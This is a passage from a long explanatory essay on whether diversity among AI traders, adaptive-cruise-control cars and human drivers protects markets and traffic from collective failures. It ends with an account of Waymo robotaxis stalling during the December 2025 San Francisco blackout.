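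In one version, the price fully reflects every trade, so after two purchases it is about 84. A trader who also considers those purchases should value the asset at 70 with a blue signal, which is below the price, and at about 93 with a white one, which is above it. The right decision is therefore always to follow one's own signal. LLMs did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In the other version, the price-setter assumes only a 15% chance that anybody has real information, and so adjusts the price slowly. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but a well-informed trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69, and so should expect to profit by buying against that signal. LLMs still followed their signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

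The professionals traded the same way regardless of their signal in around 20% of decisions, compared with 0–9% for the LLMs. When the LLMs did this, they traded against the crowd. In this game, the protective variety lies in the signals spread among the traders, and copying hides that information from the market. The 32 professionals copied more than the identical LLMs did, so they preserved less of the variety.

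The reason is a flaw in the models' reasoning. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from the signal alone (70 for white, 30 for blue) and left out what the other trades revealed. In the slow-price version, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the LLMs never herded and earned an average of 3.8 lire, the game's currency. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and earned 15 lire.

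A firm that trades for profit would want the agents that earn 15, so ordinary commercial tuning could remove the plain models' independence. That independence is also a hidden safety margin, since nobody designed it.

Liu raises a more basic objection in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of conference slides responding to the paper of the same name. Almost all the information that AI systems receive is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private signal for them in a real market. Economists use the term *spurious herding* when traders act alike because they have the same information, without copying anyone. Refusing to follow the crowd does not protect against spurious herding, which is what happened in the false-commentary experiment. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave monoculture out of their study, so their result is compatible with that of Ross and colleagues.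 Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, and suggests that the models may have learned from finance professionals that herding is bad.

A more worrying variation on the game reversed the usual colour convention, so that red stood for a high value and green for a low one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, a weakness that had not shown when the colours followed convention. Llama 3 also carried over the usual meaning of green in some of its explanations, while Nova Pro mostly traded correctly and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. In a market of Claude 3.5 copies, every trader would have bought on bad news and sold on good. With an even mixture of the four models, about half the traders would have been largely unaffected, an example of what ecologists call response diversity.

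Hansen and Lee also tried to create variety by giving the agents different characters, including a human driven partly by greed and fear, a professional trader and a rule-following robo-adviser, but the agents' trading barely changed. Running fifty personalities on one model may therefore give a firm little more variety than running a single personality.

### Bubbles in laboratory markets

Economists have produced price bubbles in laboratory markets with human traders since the 1980s. In one design, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, a share pays 0.4 or 1 with equal probability and cash earns 5%. At the end, every share is redeemed for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 in every round, and any trader can calculate this.

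In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 of these markets with people and others with 20 copies of a single LLM. The average human price missed the true value by about 21, or one and a half times that value. GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, missed by about 5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.7. People's strategies were more varied than the LLM agents', yet people produced by far the larger bubbles in these markets.

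Uniformity did more harm in a market studied in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025). The market resembles farming, where a high expected price leads growers to produce more, which lowers the price. Six participants forecast the next price, and the actual price is 20/21 × (123 − their average forecast), plus a little noise. The price settles at 60.

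If the last price was 40 and everyone expects it to stay there, the new price is 79. If everyone then expects 79, the next price is 42, then 77, and the swings shrink by only about 5% per round. If half the group always forecasts 60 and the other half repeats the last price, the prices after 40 are 69.5, 55.5 and 62, and the swings have nearly stopped. With people, the price usually settled within 10 rounds. GPT-3.5 agents, which mostly expected the price to stay near its last level, needed about 25. GPT-4 agents needed 10 to 15 even though their strategies also varied less than people's, so uniformity doesn't explain all of GPT-3.5's delay.

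LLM markets are not reliably calm either. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, April 2026) tested 14 models in a similar market, with shares worth 14. DeepSeek V3 priced the shares almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini were off by more than 10. The newer Llama 3.3 70B was off by about 0.2. During bubbles, the agents wrote more often in their plans about selling overpriced shares to a later buyer.

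Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the price of a share worth 60, and higher forecasts raise the price. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Most models produced a bubble either in every run or in none. The researchers then ran the same market 50 times with six different models as the agents.

| Six traders in the market | Runs | Runs with a bubble |
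|---|---|---|
| People (an earlier experiment) | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 20 | 20 |
| OLMO-Think only | 17 | 17 |
| R1-Llama only | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma only | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash only | 6 | 0 |
| One of each of these six models | 50 | 26 |

Only two of the six models form bubbles on their own, so a market filled with copies of one model chosen at random would have a one in three chance of a bubble. Mixing the models raised the chance to about one in two. The mixed market was less prone to bubbles than one filled with Qwen3-14B, which always formed them, but more prone than one filled with Gemini 3 Flash, which never did.

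The steadier models behaved differently when they traded alongside other models. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among copies of itself. Alongside five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started at 60 but then switched to following the trend, because forecasts earned money when they matched the others. It also earned more than the Qwen agents. Bubbles formed slightly faster with Gemini 3 Flash in the market than with six Qwen agents, while one GPT-5 Mini agent slowed them down. The results also varied when Ouyang and Sui mixed two models in equal numbers. Some pairings had smaller errors than the worse model alone, but others were about as bad.

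These results should be read with some caution. Saxena and colleagues tried only one mixture of six different models. When they asked the models about the instructions, several of the more advanced ones recognised the experiment, which dates from 2008, or its main result. Results also depend on the setting, since GPT-4o Mini formed large bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's market but none in that of Saxena and colleagues. Finally, the share had a fixed value that could be found by dividing 3 by 0.05. Real companies have no such fixed value, so the experiment makes traders who can do this calculation look more skilled than they are.

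Differences in how traders were rewarded probably explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In the herding game, traders earned the difference between the asset's true value and its price, so ignoring the crowd was often right. In the forecasting markets, participants earned money by predicting a price that the other participants' forecasts determined, so it made sense to follow the crowd, and the more adaptable models did. Fund managers face a similar incentive when their investors compare them with one another every quarter.

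LLMs are only one kind of AI trader. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the researcher Sophia Kazinnik described a financial-stability experiment in which agents that learn by trial and error tended strongly to exit early, while LLMs coped with the same conditions. She called this "a new form of model risk". Results about LLMs may not apply to the other systems that trading firms use.

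### Reacting to one another

Agents built on different models can still move together if they respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop this argument mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, and Lee is also one of the two researchers who conducted the herding experiment.

In a simplified model, each agent has a 1% chance of selling for its own reasons, plus a fraction d of the selling rate it observes among the others. The overall rate x is then 1% + d·x, which gives x = 1%/(1 − d). The rate is 2% when d is 0.5 and 10% when d is 0.9. As long as d stays constant and the agents' own reasons are independent, a large group sells at a steady rate that buyers can prepare for. But if agents defer to others more when the market is nervous, and d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, every agent's selling rate rises fivefold at once. This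 can happen even if no bad news has hit all the agents and they don't share a model, because the rise in deference is itself the common factor.

If this is right, counting model providers would miss part of the risk, and so would testing each model alone on the scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did. The size of the effect is unknown, since Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration to real markets as an open problem. The experiments suggest that d depends on the circumstances, as it was close to zero for the plain LLMs in the herding game and much higher for Gemini 3 Flash among trend-followers.

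They also argue that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. That conclusion assumes that some harmful actions are irreversible and that no review can catch them in time, which isn't always true in trading. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010, and a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini.

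Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, look for similarity inside the models. They divide a trading system into a *representation*, which turns market data into features, and a *readout*, which weighs those features to forecast the next return. Two firms with the same representation but different readouts would often make different forecasts, so they would look diverse. But if the representation omits something, such as how much borrowed money other funds are using, neither firm can react to it.

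Their mathematics shows that the average disagreement between two forecasts cannot exceed a limit, which depends on the distance between the two representations and between the two readouts. As the representations become more alike, the limit falls. This doesn't prove that disagreement shrinks in a crisis, because the limit applies to an average over all market conditions and the actual disagreement may already be far below it.

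The paper proposes a simulation with two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by the same amount in calm markets, but only one group shares similar representations. It hypothesizes that this group will sell together after a large shock, and that the danger begins at a threshold of similarity well before the agents become identical. The paper reports no results, so these predictions are untested. It does describe a plausible way for the situation of August 2007 to return, but with the overlap inside the models, where lists of shareholdings would not reveal it.

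### Measuring similarity, or instructing it away

Ross and colleagues want regulators to measure the correlation between models in use, as well as test each model separately. They also see a collective action problem, because each firm gains by choosing the most capable model available, even if the market would be safer with a wider mixture. A firm that picks a weaker model to add variety bears the whole disadvantage but gets only a small part of the benefit.

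Ouyang and Sui added instructions to every agent's prompt that discouraged trend-chasing and directed attention to the share's basic value, and the bubbles shrank. Instructions that encouraged speculation made the bubbles larger. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents, though they acknowledge that many deployed systems don't run on prompts.

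A rule telling agents to rely on the displayed value would deliberately make them more alike, much as a circuit breaker stops every trader at once. It works in the laboratory because the share's basic value is known and correct. The rule would probably have protected the agents in the false-commentary experiment, but if the displayed value had been wrong, it would have led them all to trade on the error.

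## Lines of cars: human drivers and adaptive cruise control

Unlike a trader who thinks the crowd is wrong and can stay out of the market, a driver in a single lane has to respond to the car in front, so a flaw in how drivers respond affects the whole line. Suppose a line of cars is moving at 80 km/h and the first one briefly slows by 5 km/h. If each driver slows by a fifth more than the driver ahead, the second car slows by 6 km/h, the third by 7.2, and the seventeenth has to stop. If each driver slows by a tenth less than the driver ahead, the seventeenth slows by under 1 km/h.

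The second line has *string stability*, meaning that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. An unstable line produces *stop-and-go waves*, in which cars halt and set off again with no accident or roadworks ahead. The wave moves backwards along the road because cars join the jam at its rear and leave from its front.

Late reactions are a large part of why slowdowns grow along a line of cars. A driver who brakes a second late gets closer to the car in front, and has to go more slowly than that car for a while to restore the usual gap. The next driver faces a larger slowdown and also reacts late.

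Human drivers can produce these waves without automated cars on the road. In a 2007 experiment in Japan, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had about twenty people drive round a circular track, starting at the same speed and distance apart. A jam formed although nothing blocked the track, as Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2022) recount in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*. So variety among drivers does not guarantee smooth traffic. That variety could still be a hidden safety margin if automated cars amplify disturbances more than people do.

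### The rule inside the car

Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) also measures the distance to the car in front and slows down to keep a gap. Drivers usually choose a short, medium or long gap, which is set in seconds. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second stays 30 metres back, plus the few metres it would leave at a standstill.

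Carmakers keep their software secret. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, therefore approximated it with a formula:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car in front − own speed)

The desired gap is the standstill distance plus the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed. The sensor readings arrive up to a second late.

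Their figures for one full-size saloon on its shortest setting show how the rule goes wrong. The standstill distance is 8 m, the time gap 0.82 seconds and the delay 0.95 seconds. At 22.4 m/s (50 mph), the target gap is 26.4 m. If the car in front suddenly drops to 19.7 m/s (44 mph), the target gap at the new speed is 24.2 m, so the gap should shrink by 2.2 m. It shrinks by 2.6 m before the saloon reacts at all. The saloon then brakes at only about 1 m/s², and the gap shrinks by several more metres before the two speeds match. To restore the gap, the saloon has to slow to below 44 mph, and the car behind must respond to that lower speed.

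### Seven models, all unstable

Gunter and colleagues tested seven cars of the 2018 model year, from two makes, over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, a car with its ACC switched on followed another car that alternated between two speeds, raised and lowered its speed in steps, or slowed for five seconds and then recovered. The researchers fitted the formula to each model at its shortest and longest gap settings and calculated that a line of such cars would be string unstable in all 14 cases.

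The researchers checked the result for the saloon with a real line of cars. Seven identical saloons, with their ACC on the shortest setting, followed a computer-controlled research car at 50 mph. When the research car slowed by 6 mph, each saloon slowed more than the one ahead. The last lost about 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system returned control to the driver. Growth from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars is about 23% per car. The fitted formula had predicted a loss of only 21 mph, so it may understate the instability of the real cars.

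Mixing the seven models, instead of running seven copies of one car, would not have cured the fault. A disturbance's total growth along a line is the product of its growth at each car, so if every car enlarges a slow disturbance, any mixture of them will too, in any order. Mixing could still slow the growth somewhat, because the models differ in which rhythms of speeding up and slowing down they amplify most, so no single rhythm would be amplified the most by every car.

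The car model made a large difference, though. In simulated lines of identical cars on the shortest setting, one mid-size SUV failed in any line longer than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback managed lines of up to 15, beyond which every model failed. A driver in a line of the hatchbacks would be better off than one in a varied line that included the SUV.

Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and they warn that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

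### Ten cars from seven makes

A European test used a mix of cars closer to that on real roads. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, ran ten cars from seven makes in a single line at a Hungarian test track. The cars were petrol, hybrid and electric, from model years 2016 to 2019. The researchers repeated the test with the cars in several orders, which separates the behaviour of the whole line from the quirks of any one car.

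On a flat circular area, at 30 to 40 km/h, the gap setting determined whether a disturbance grew along the line of cars. When all the cars used their shortest gap, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. On the medium gap it hardly changed, and on the longest it shrank by almost half. The line was just as varied in all three cases, so variety can't explain why it was unstable at one setting and stable at another.

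The second track had hills and bends. The lead car held a steady speed and nobody braked on purpose, but small changes of slope were enough to start a wave. In one run at the shortest gap setting, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to nearly 10 km/h. The typical disturbance grew along the line at every gap setting, although it hardly grew in the rear half of the long-gap lines. There were no crashes in the whole campaign, but in several cases the driver or the automatic emergency brake had to intervene.

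One car, a Toyota RAV4, appeared to damp disturbances at every setting and on both tracks. Ciuffo and colleagues are cautious about this because a car's result also depends on its place in the line. If the result holds up, the remedy is a better controller, and one was already on sale in 2019.

They also tried a deliberate mixture of settings on the hilly track, with one or two cars in the middle on the longest gap and the rest on the shortest. This reduced the growth of disturbances only slightly, mainly for the cars close to the cautious ones, but it had a larger effect on traffic flow. Cars that have just slowed down tend to leave bigger gaps as they speed up again, so fewer pass a given point each hour. One or two cautious cars cut this loss considerably, and at the higher speeds the mixed line let more cars through after a slowdown than a line with uniform settings.

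That benefit of variety is real but limited. When every car keeps a long gap, the line is calmer but carries the fewest cars. Only the short-gap lines came near the 2,000 cars an hour that human drivers manage, but on the flat track a slowdown of 20 km/h reduced their flow by 407 cars an hour, compared with 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. The mixture was a compromise between low capacity and large losses after a slowdown, and Ciuffo and colleagues say the result depends heavily on the shape of that track.

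Other field tests are consistent with this. Ciuffo and colleagues describe one by Knoop and colleagues in which seven cars of four makes drove almost 500 km on public roads. The line became unstable when all seven cars used ACC. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reports that experiments gave conflicting results, and that short time gaps led to instability and longer ones to stability.

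Comparisons with human drivers are rarer. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed data from 2019 and found that 87.5% of the estimates for human drivers were string stable, while the commercial ACC systems were unstable. This supports a human advantage, but the lines with human drivers came from a campaign with only five cars, too few to show what happens in a long queue. Test drivers may not be typical either. In the Hungarian campaign, the researchers told the human drivers to close widening gaps and warned them by radio about danger ahead, which made them more alike than ordinary motorists.

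The newest cars in the tests by Gunter and by Ciuffo date from 2018 and 2019. Carmakers can change ACC software, so the results may not apply to newer cars.

### Twenty-five drivers in Hefei

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for human variety on the road. It uses recordings of 25 human-driven cars following one another along a straight road in Hefei, China. In the run shown in detail, the drivers' small changes of speed stayed scattered and no wave formed.

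No comparable recording exists for a long line of cars on ACC, so Zhou and colleagues simulated one. For four runs, they kept the recorded movements of the lead car and replaced the 24 people behind it with automated drivers that all used Gunter and colleagues' formula with the same values.

| Run | Average speed, people (km/h) | Spread of speeds: people | Spread of speeds: simulated ACC | Time below 5 km/h: people | Time below 5 km/h: simulated ACC | Extra fuel with ACC |
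|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 28 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 0.3% | 35.5% | 370% |
| Mild disturbance | 29 | 11.6 | 35.1 | 8.6% | 40.5% | 396% |
| Strong disturbance | 45 | 26.8 | 47.3 | 15.2% | 36.0% | 331% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 13 | 7.2 | 18.5 | 10.2% | 43.8% | 169% |

The average speeds of the two lines were almost the same in each run. The simulated cars used far more fuel because they kept stopping and speeding up again.

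Zhou and colleagues think that people avoid this by how they adjust their following distance. A car on ACC keeps roughly the same time gap at all speeds, so its distance grows linearly with speed. People's distances vary much more. The shortest also grow linearly, but the longest grow slowly up to about 24 km/h and then much faster than a fixed time gap would require.

A second experiment shows where the bend comes from. In 109 runs, eleven drivers followed a lead car through the same changes of speed. At any given speed, their time gaps formed a bell-shaped cluster with a long tail on one side. The cluster reflects habit, and the tail consists of occasional, much more cautious gaps. As speed rises, the tail stretches. In the fitted model, the 95th-percentile time gap falls until 23.7 km/h and then rises again. All eleven drivers had such a turning point, between about 14 and 34 km/h.

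The extra distance works as a buffer. Suppose a driver is 10 m further back than necessary, and the car in front slows by 2 m/s for three seconds. The gap shrinks by 6 m, but the driver doesn't need to brake, so the car behind isn't affected. A system designed to hold an exact gap has to react at once, which passes the slowdown on to the car behind.

### How far the Hefei result reaches

The mechanism makes sense, but the comparison between people and ACC is weak in several places.

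The simulated cars behave in ways that real cars could not. The simulation limits the acceleration that the system can request to 3 m/s² in either direction, yet the typical acceleration, including hard braking, was 6.2 m/s² over the stable run and 8.5 m/s² in the strong-disturbance run. The second figure is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, and no driver would tolerate it. In the Hungarian tests, the last car in a short-gap line used 35% to 71% more energy at the wheels than the leader. That penalty is far smaller than the 169% to 396% in the simulation, although the two comparisons have different baselines.

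The formula may also not describe real ACC in slow traffic. Three of the four simulated runs average between 13 and 30 km/h, but Gunter and colleagues tested their seven cars only above 40 km/h, the lowest speed at which some of the systems work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their fuel figures come from one calibrated system and do not predict how ACC behaves in general.

The human drivers were also less calm than the headline suggests. Zhou and colleagues selected four runs ranging from smooth driving to "strongly amplified oscillation", and in the strong-disturbance run people spent 15% of the time almost at a standstill. Rui Jiang, one of the paper's authors, had earlier reported with other colleagues that, in the same Hefei experiment, fluctuations in speed grew along the line of 25 cars, quickly at first and then more slowly. This doesn't contradict the finding that no organised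 wave appeared in the run shown, but it does suggest that "dissipate" is too favourable a description of what human drivers do.

The results from the circular track in Japan and the road in Hefei can both be accurate for human drivers. On an open road, a disturbance leaves the experiment after the twenty-fifth car, even if it has grown on the way. On a ring, the first car follows the last, so the disturbance comes round again and keeps growing. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang show mathematically that small experiments can make traffic look more stable than it is, because an unstable mixture of drivers may settle into steady flow in a short line but not in a longer one.

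The protective trait that Zhou and colleagues identify is a pattern within each driver, which is the largest difficulty for the idea that variety acts as a hidden safety margin. All eleven drivers left more spare distance at higher speeds and an unusually long gap now and then. The first behaviour is a shared rule, and the second is within-person variability. The paper's title refers to variability, and its discussion contrasts human variety with the uniformity of machines, but an engineer could program both behaviours into a million identical cars, and each would keep the buffer.

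The simulation can't show whether differences between drivers matter, because its automated cars were identical to one another and also differed from the human drivers in spacing rule, delay and strength of response. A fairer test of uniformity would give each simulated car slightly different ACC settings and see whether the waves disappear, though the mathematics of car-following suggests that they would not.

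### What differences between drivers do

Ehrhardt and Tordeux (2024), in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models*, ask what happens when drivers follow the same basic rule with different strengths. In the simplest version of the rule, T is the desired time gap, λ₁ is how strongly a driver moves towards the speed that suits the present gap, and λ₂ is how strongly the driver matches the speed of the car in front. If all drivers are identical, small disturbances die out when

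T(λ₁/2 + λ₂) ≥ 1

A driver can help keep a line of cars stable by leaving more room or responding more firmly. Gunter and colleagues' fitted values can be put into the same form (λ₁ is k₁ times T, and λ₂ is k₂). Across the 14 cases, the left-hand side is between 0.15 and 0.45, well short of 1. Including the sensor delay would make the test even harder to pass. If its short-gap responses stayed the same, the saloon would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be stable, three times its shortest setting.

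Now let driver number n respond a times as strongly as the standard driver, with a different fixed a for each person. A driver with a = 0.5 speeds up and slows down half as hard as the standard driver in the same situation. The condition becomes

T(λ₁/2 + λ₂) ≥ average of 1/a

If everybody has a = 1, the right-hand side is 1, as before. If half the drivers have a = 0.5 and half have a = 1.5, the average of a is still 1, but the average of 1/a is (2 + 0.67)/2, or 1.33. The sluggish drivers add more to the requirement than the keen ones take away, because 1/a climbs steeply as a approaches zero. Whenever the average of a is 1, the average of 1/a is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the drivers are the same.

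For a more realistic spread, suppose a is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. The average of 1/a is then the integral of 1/a over that range, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. (Ehrhardt and Tordeux print a different closed form, which would give 1.25.) A group of identical drivers with a one-second time gap, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5 just passes the test, since 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. A group with the same values but this spread of responses fails, and would need a time gap of 1.10 seconds to pass.

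So fixed differences between drivers weaken the guarantee. A line that misses the condition may still be stable, particularly if it is short, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The effect is also modest, about 10% in this example, and it assumes that the groups being compared have the same average strength of response. A varied group that responds more firmly on average can easily be more stable than a uniform one that responds too weakly.

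Ehrhardt and Tordeux also consider drivers with a constant bias, who always accelerate a little more or a little less than the rule requires. These biases have no effect on stability in simple linear rules, but can reduce it in a more realistic nonlinear rule. They simulated 20 cars on a 230-metre ring with a rule that is always stable when the drivers are identical. When they gave each driver a random bias, a stop-and-go wave formed.

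Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang reach a related result by dividing drivers into types. In their example, one type is very stable and the other slightly unstable, and the traffic as a whole is stable only if more than 88% of the drivers are the stable type. In a simulation of 500 cars, the speeds drifted further apart with 80% stable drivers and settled down with 88.2%. The order of the drivers in the line does not affect stability.

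They also prove that any mixture of the two types is stable if both types are stable. In these models, stability depends on how many drivers of each type there are and how strongly each type damps or amplifies a disturbance, so variety by itself neither endangers nor protects the line. A few drivers who amplify disturbances can cancel the damping of many others, which is a reason to replace them if the replacement is better.

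### One car that calms the rest

Supporters of automation can point to experiments in which a well-designed system damped stop-and-go waves. In the experiments reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Raphael Stern and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a ring 260 metres round, a set-up much like the Japanese one. All the cars had human drivers, but a computer could take over the speed of one of them while a trained driver steered. In one run, a wave was clearly visible after 93 seconds, and at 327 seconds the computer-controlled car was damping it.

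Such a car slows down earlier than a person would and leaves a larger gap, which absorbs the next wave. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of buffer among human drivers, but the car keeps it deliberately and all the time. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2024) reports that the one car significantly reduced fuel use, heavy braking and variation in speed among the 20 human drivers around it. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimated 15% cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

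The most convincing evidence comes from the end of the experiment, when the car went back to human control and the wave returned (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). The other drivers, the cars and the track were unchanged, so the wave must have returned mainly because of how that one car was driven.

Ji and colleagues point out that the waves on the 20-car ring were about ten times as dense as those on real roads, which leaves more for a smoothing car to remove. Researchers therefore tested 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in what *Control of multi-agent systems* describes as the largest such experiment on an open highway at the time. Roadside cameras recorded every vehicle, including those outside the experiment. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single vehicle, driving differently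 from the rest in one of the four lanes, reduced both swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles.

The benefit on ordinary roads is probably smaller than on the ring. Ji and colleagues took nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same highway and calculated how much less carbon dioxide vehicles would emit if each smoothed its journey without changing its arrival time or falling more than a tenth of a mile behind its actual position. The average reduction was 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and trucks could save about twice as much as cars. The study limited the distance because some smoothing methods need a gap of up to 320 metres, and in earlier field tests other drivers cut into large gaps and impatient drivers behind followed too closely.

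Bahavarnia and Taha also find that each automated car can stabilise only a certain number of human drivers when the strength of its controller's response has realistic upper and lower limits. Earlier theory had suggested that one car could stabilise any number of drivers if its controller responded strongly enough.

The smoothing car helped because it followed better than its neighbours, so the experiments are weak evidence that variety itself helps. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang's result implies that a road full of such cars would be stable too. Commercial ACC fell short partly because it did not have to do better. Ciuffo and colleagues note that it is legally treated as a comfort feature, with no requirement to keep traffic flowing smoothly. They recommend that regulators set one, which could include a minimum time gap. If every model had to pass a string-stability test, traffic would be protected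 however many makers' cars were on the road. Such a test would not catch a fault that makes a whole fleet stop at once, as has happened with robotaxis.

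## Robotaxi fleets that stop together

Among cars using adaptive cruise control, a slowdown spreads backwards from one car to the next. A fleet of *robotaxis* (driverless taxis) can instead stop all over a city at almost the same time, because every car runs the same software and turns to the same company for help. This happened to Waymo, a sister company of Google, in San Francisco in December 2025, and to the Chinese technology company Baidu in Wuhan in March 2026.

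### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car that isn't sure it can go asks a remote worker to confirm, and waits until one answers. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood still at the junctions. Waymo didn't explain the timing, but dusk may have played a part, since the sun set just before five. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling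 them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeated the error. Waymo's figure counts stops, which average 1.9 per car, though some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all.

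More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so people had to move the car in at most 64 of them. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the same week, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have got stuck on fewer than one in four of those crossings.

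The regulator had to press for these numbers. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo kept them confidential and spoke of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

### Ambulances and fire crews

The city gives its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocked the street and delayed one unit. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi operators to avoid the area. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive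 about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Dispatchers called the hotline Waymo runs for emergency crews 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls in total, mostly on hold, and the longest call took 53 minutes. Stopped Waymos also blocked seven buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes.

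The transport agency identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because refusing new passengers doesn't clear the cars already in the road. At about 2:20 p.m., before the surge at five, firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

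Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, but the large majority had nothing to do with the robotaxis. The agency says it is difficult to separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the outage itself. It also thinks the 42 incidents are an undercount, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

### Why the help desk fell behind

Waymo needs very few remote workers on a normal day. If 800 cars each need a one-minute check every four hours (240 minutes), an average of 800/240, or about three, need attention at any given moment. If a blackout makes the same cars need a check every five minutes, the average rises to 800/5, or 160. The remote workers then have 48 times as much work, even though the cars drive as well as before.

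If only 70 people are on duty, they can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 11.4 minutes on average instead of every five. It spends the extra 6.4 minutes in the queue. At any moment, about 450 of the 800 cars are waiting for somebody to look at their request, many of them in the middle of a junction.

The figure of 70 is realistic. In a February post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Electricity networks rely on the same arithmetic when they build lines for far less than the sum of their customers' peak demands.

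The example probably exaggerates the real load, though. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, and all had taken place between noon and 5:55 p.m., about 20 people could have kept up with the average load. So the requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or reached a team with few people free to handle San Francisco. Waymo did not tell the regulator how many requests came in or how long each one took.

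Poor handling of the queue may also have contributed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith suggests that the industry lacks adequate systems for ranking and assigning requests once they exceed the staff's capacity, so delays can grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Smith also points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car whose request has been answered still can't move if the car in front is waiting for an answer.

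On ordinary days, variety in the cars' circumstances kept the load low. The cars were all alike, but they met double-parked vans and confusing roadworks at different times, so their requests were scattered. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request on the same afternoon. This margin was only partly hidden, because Waymo plans its staffing around expected demand and can bring in more people. But it had set the confirmation rule during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, the same rule left less spare capacity for days with unusually many requests. Crash rates, the usual measure of robotaxi safety, would not have shown that the margin was shrinking.

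### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

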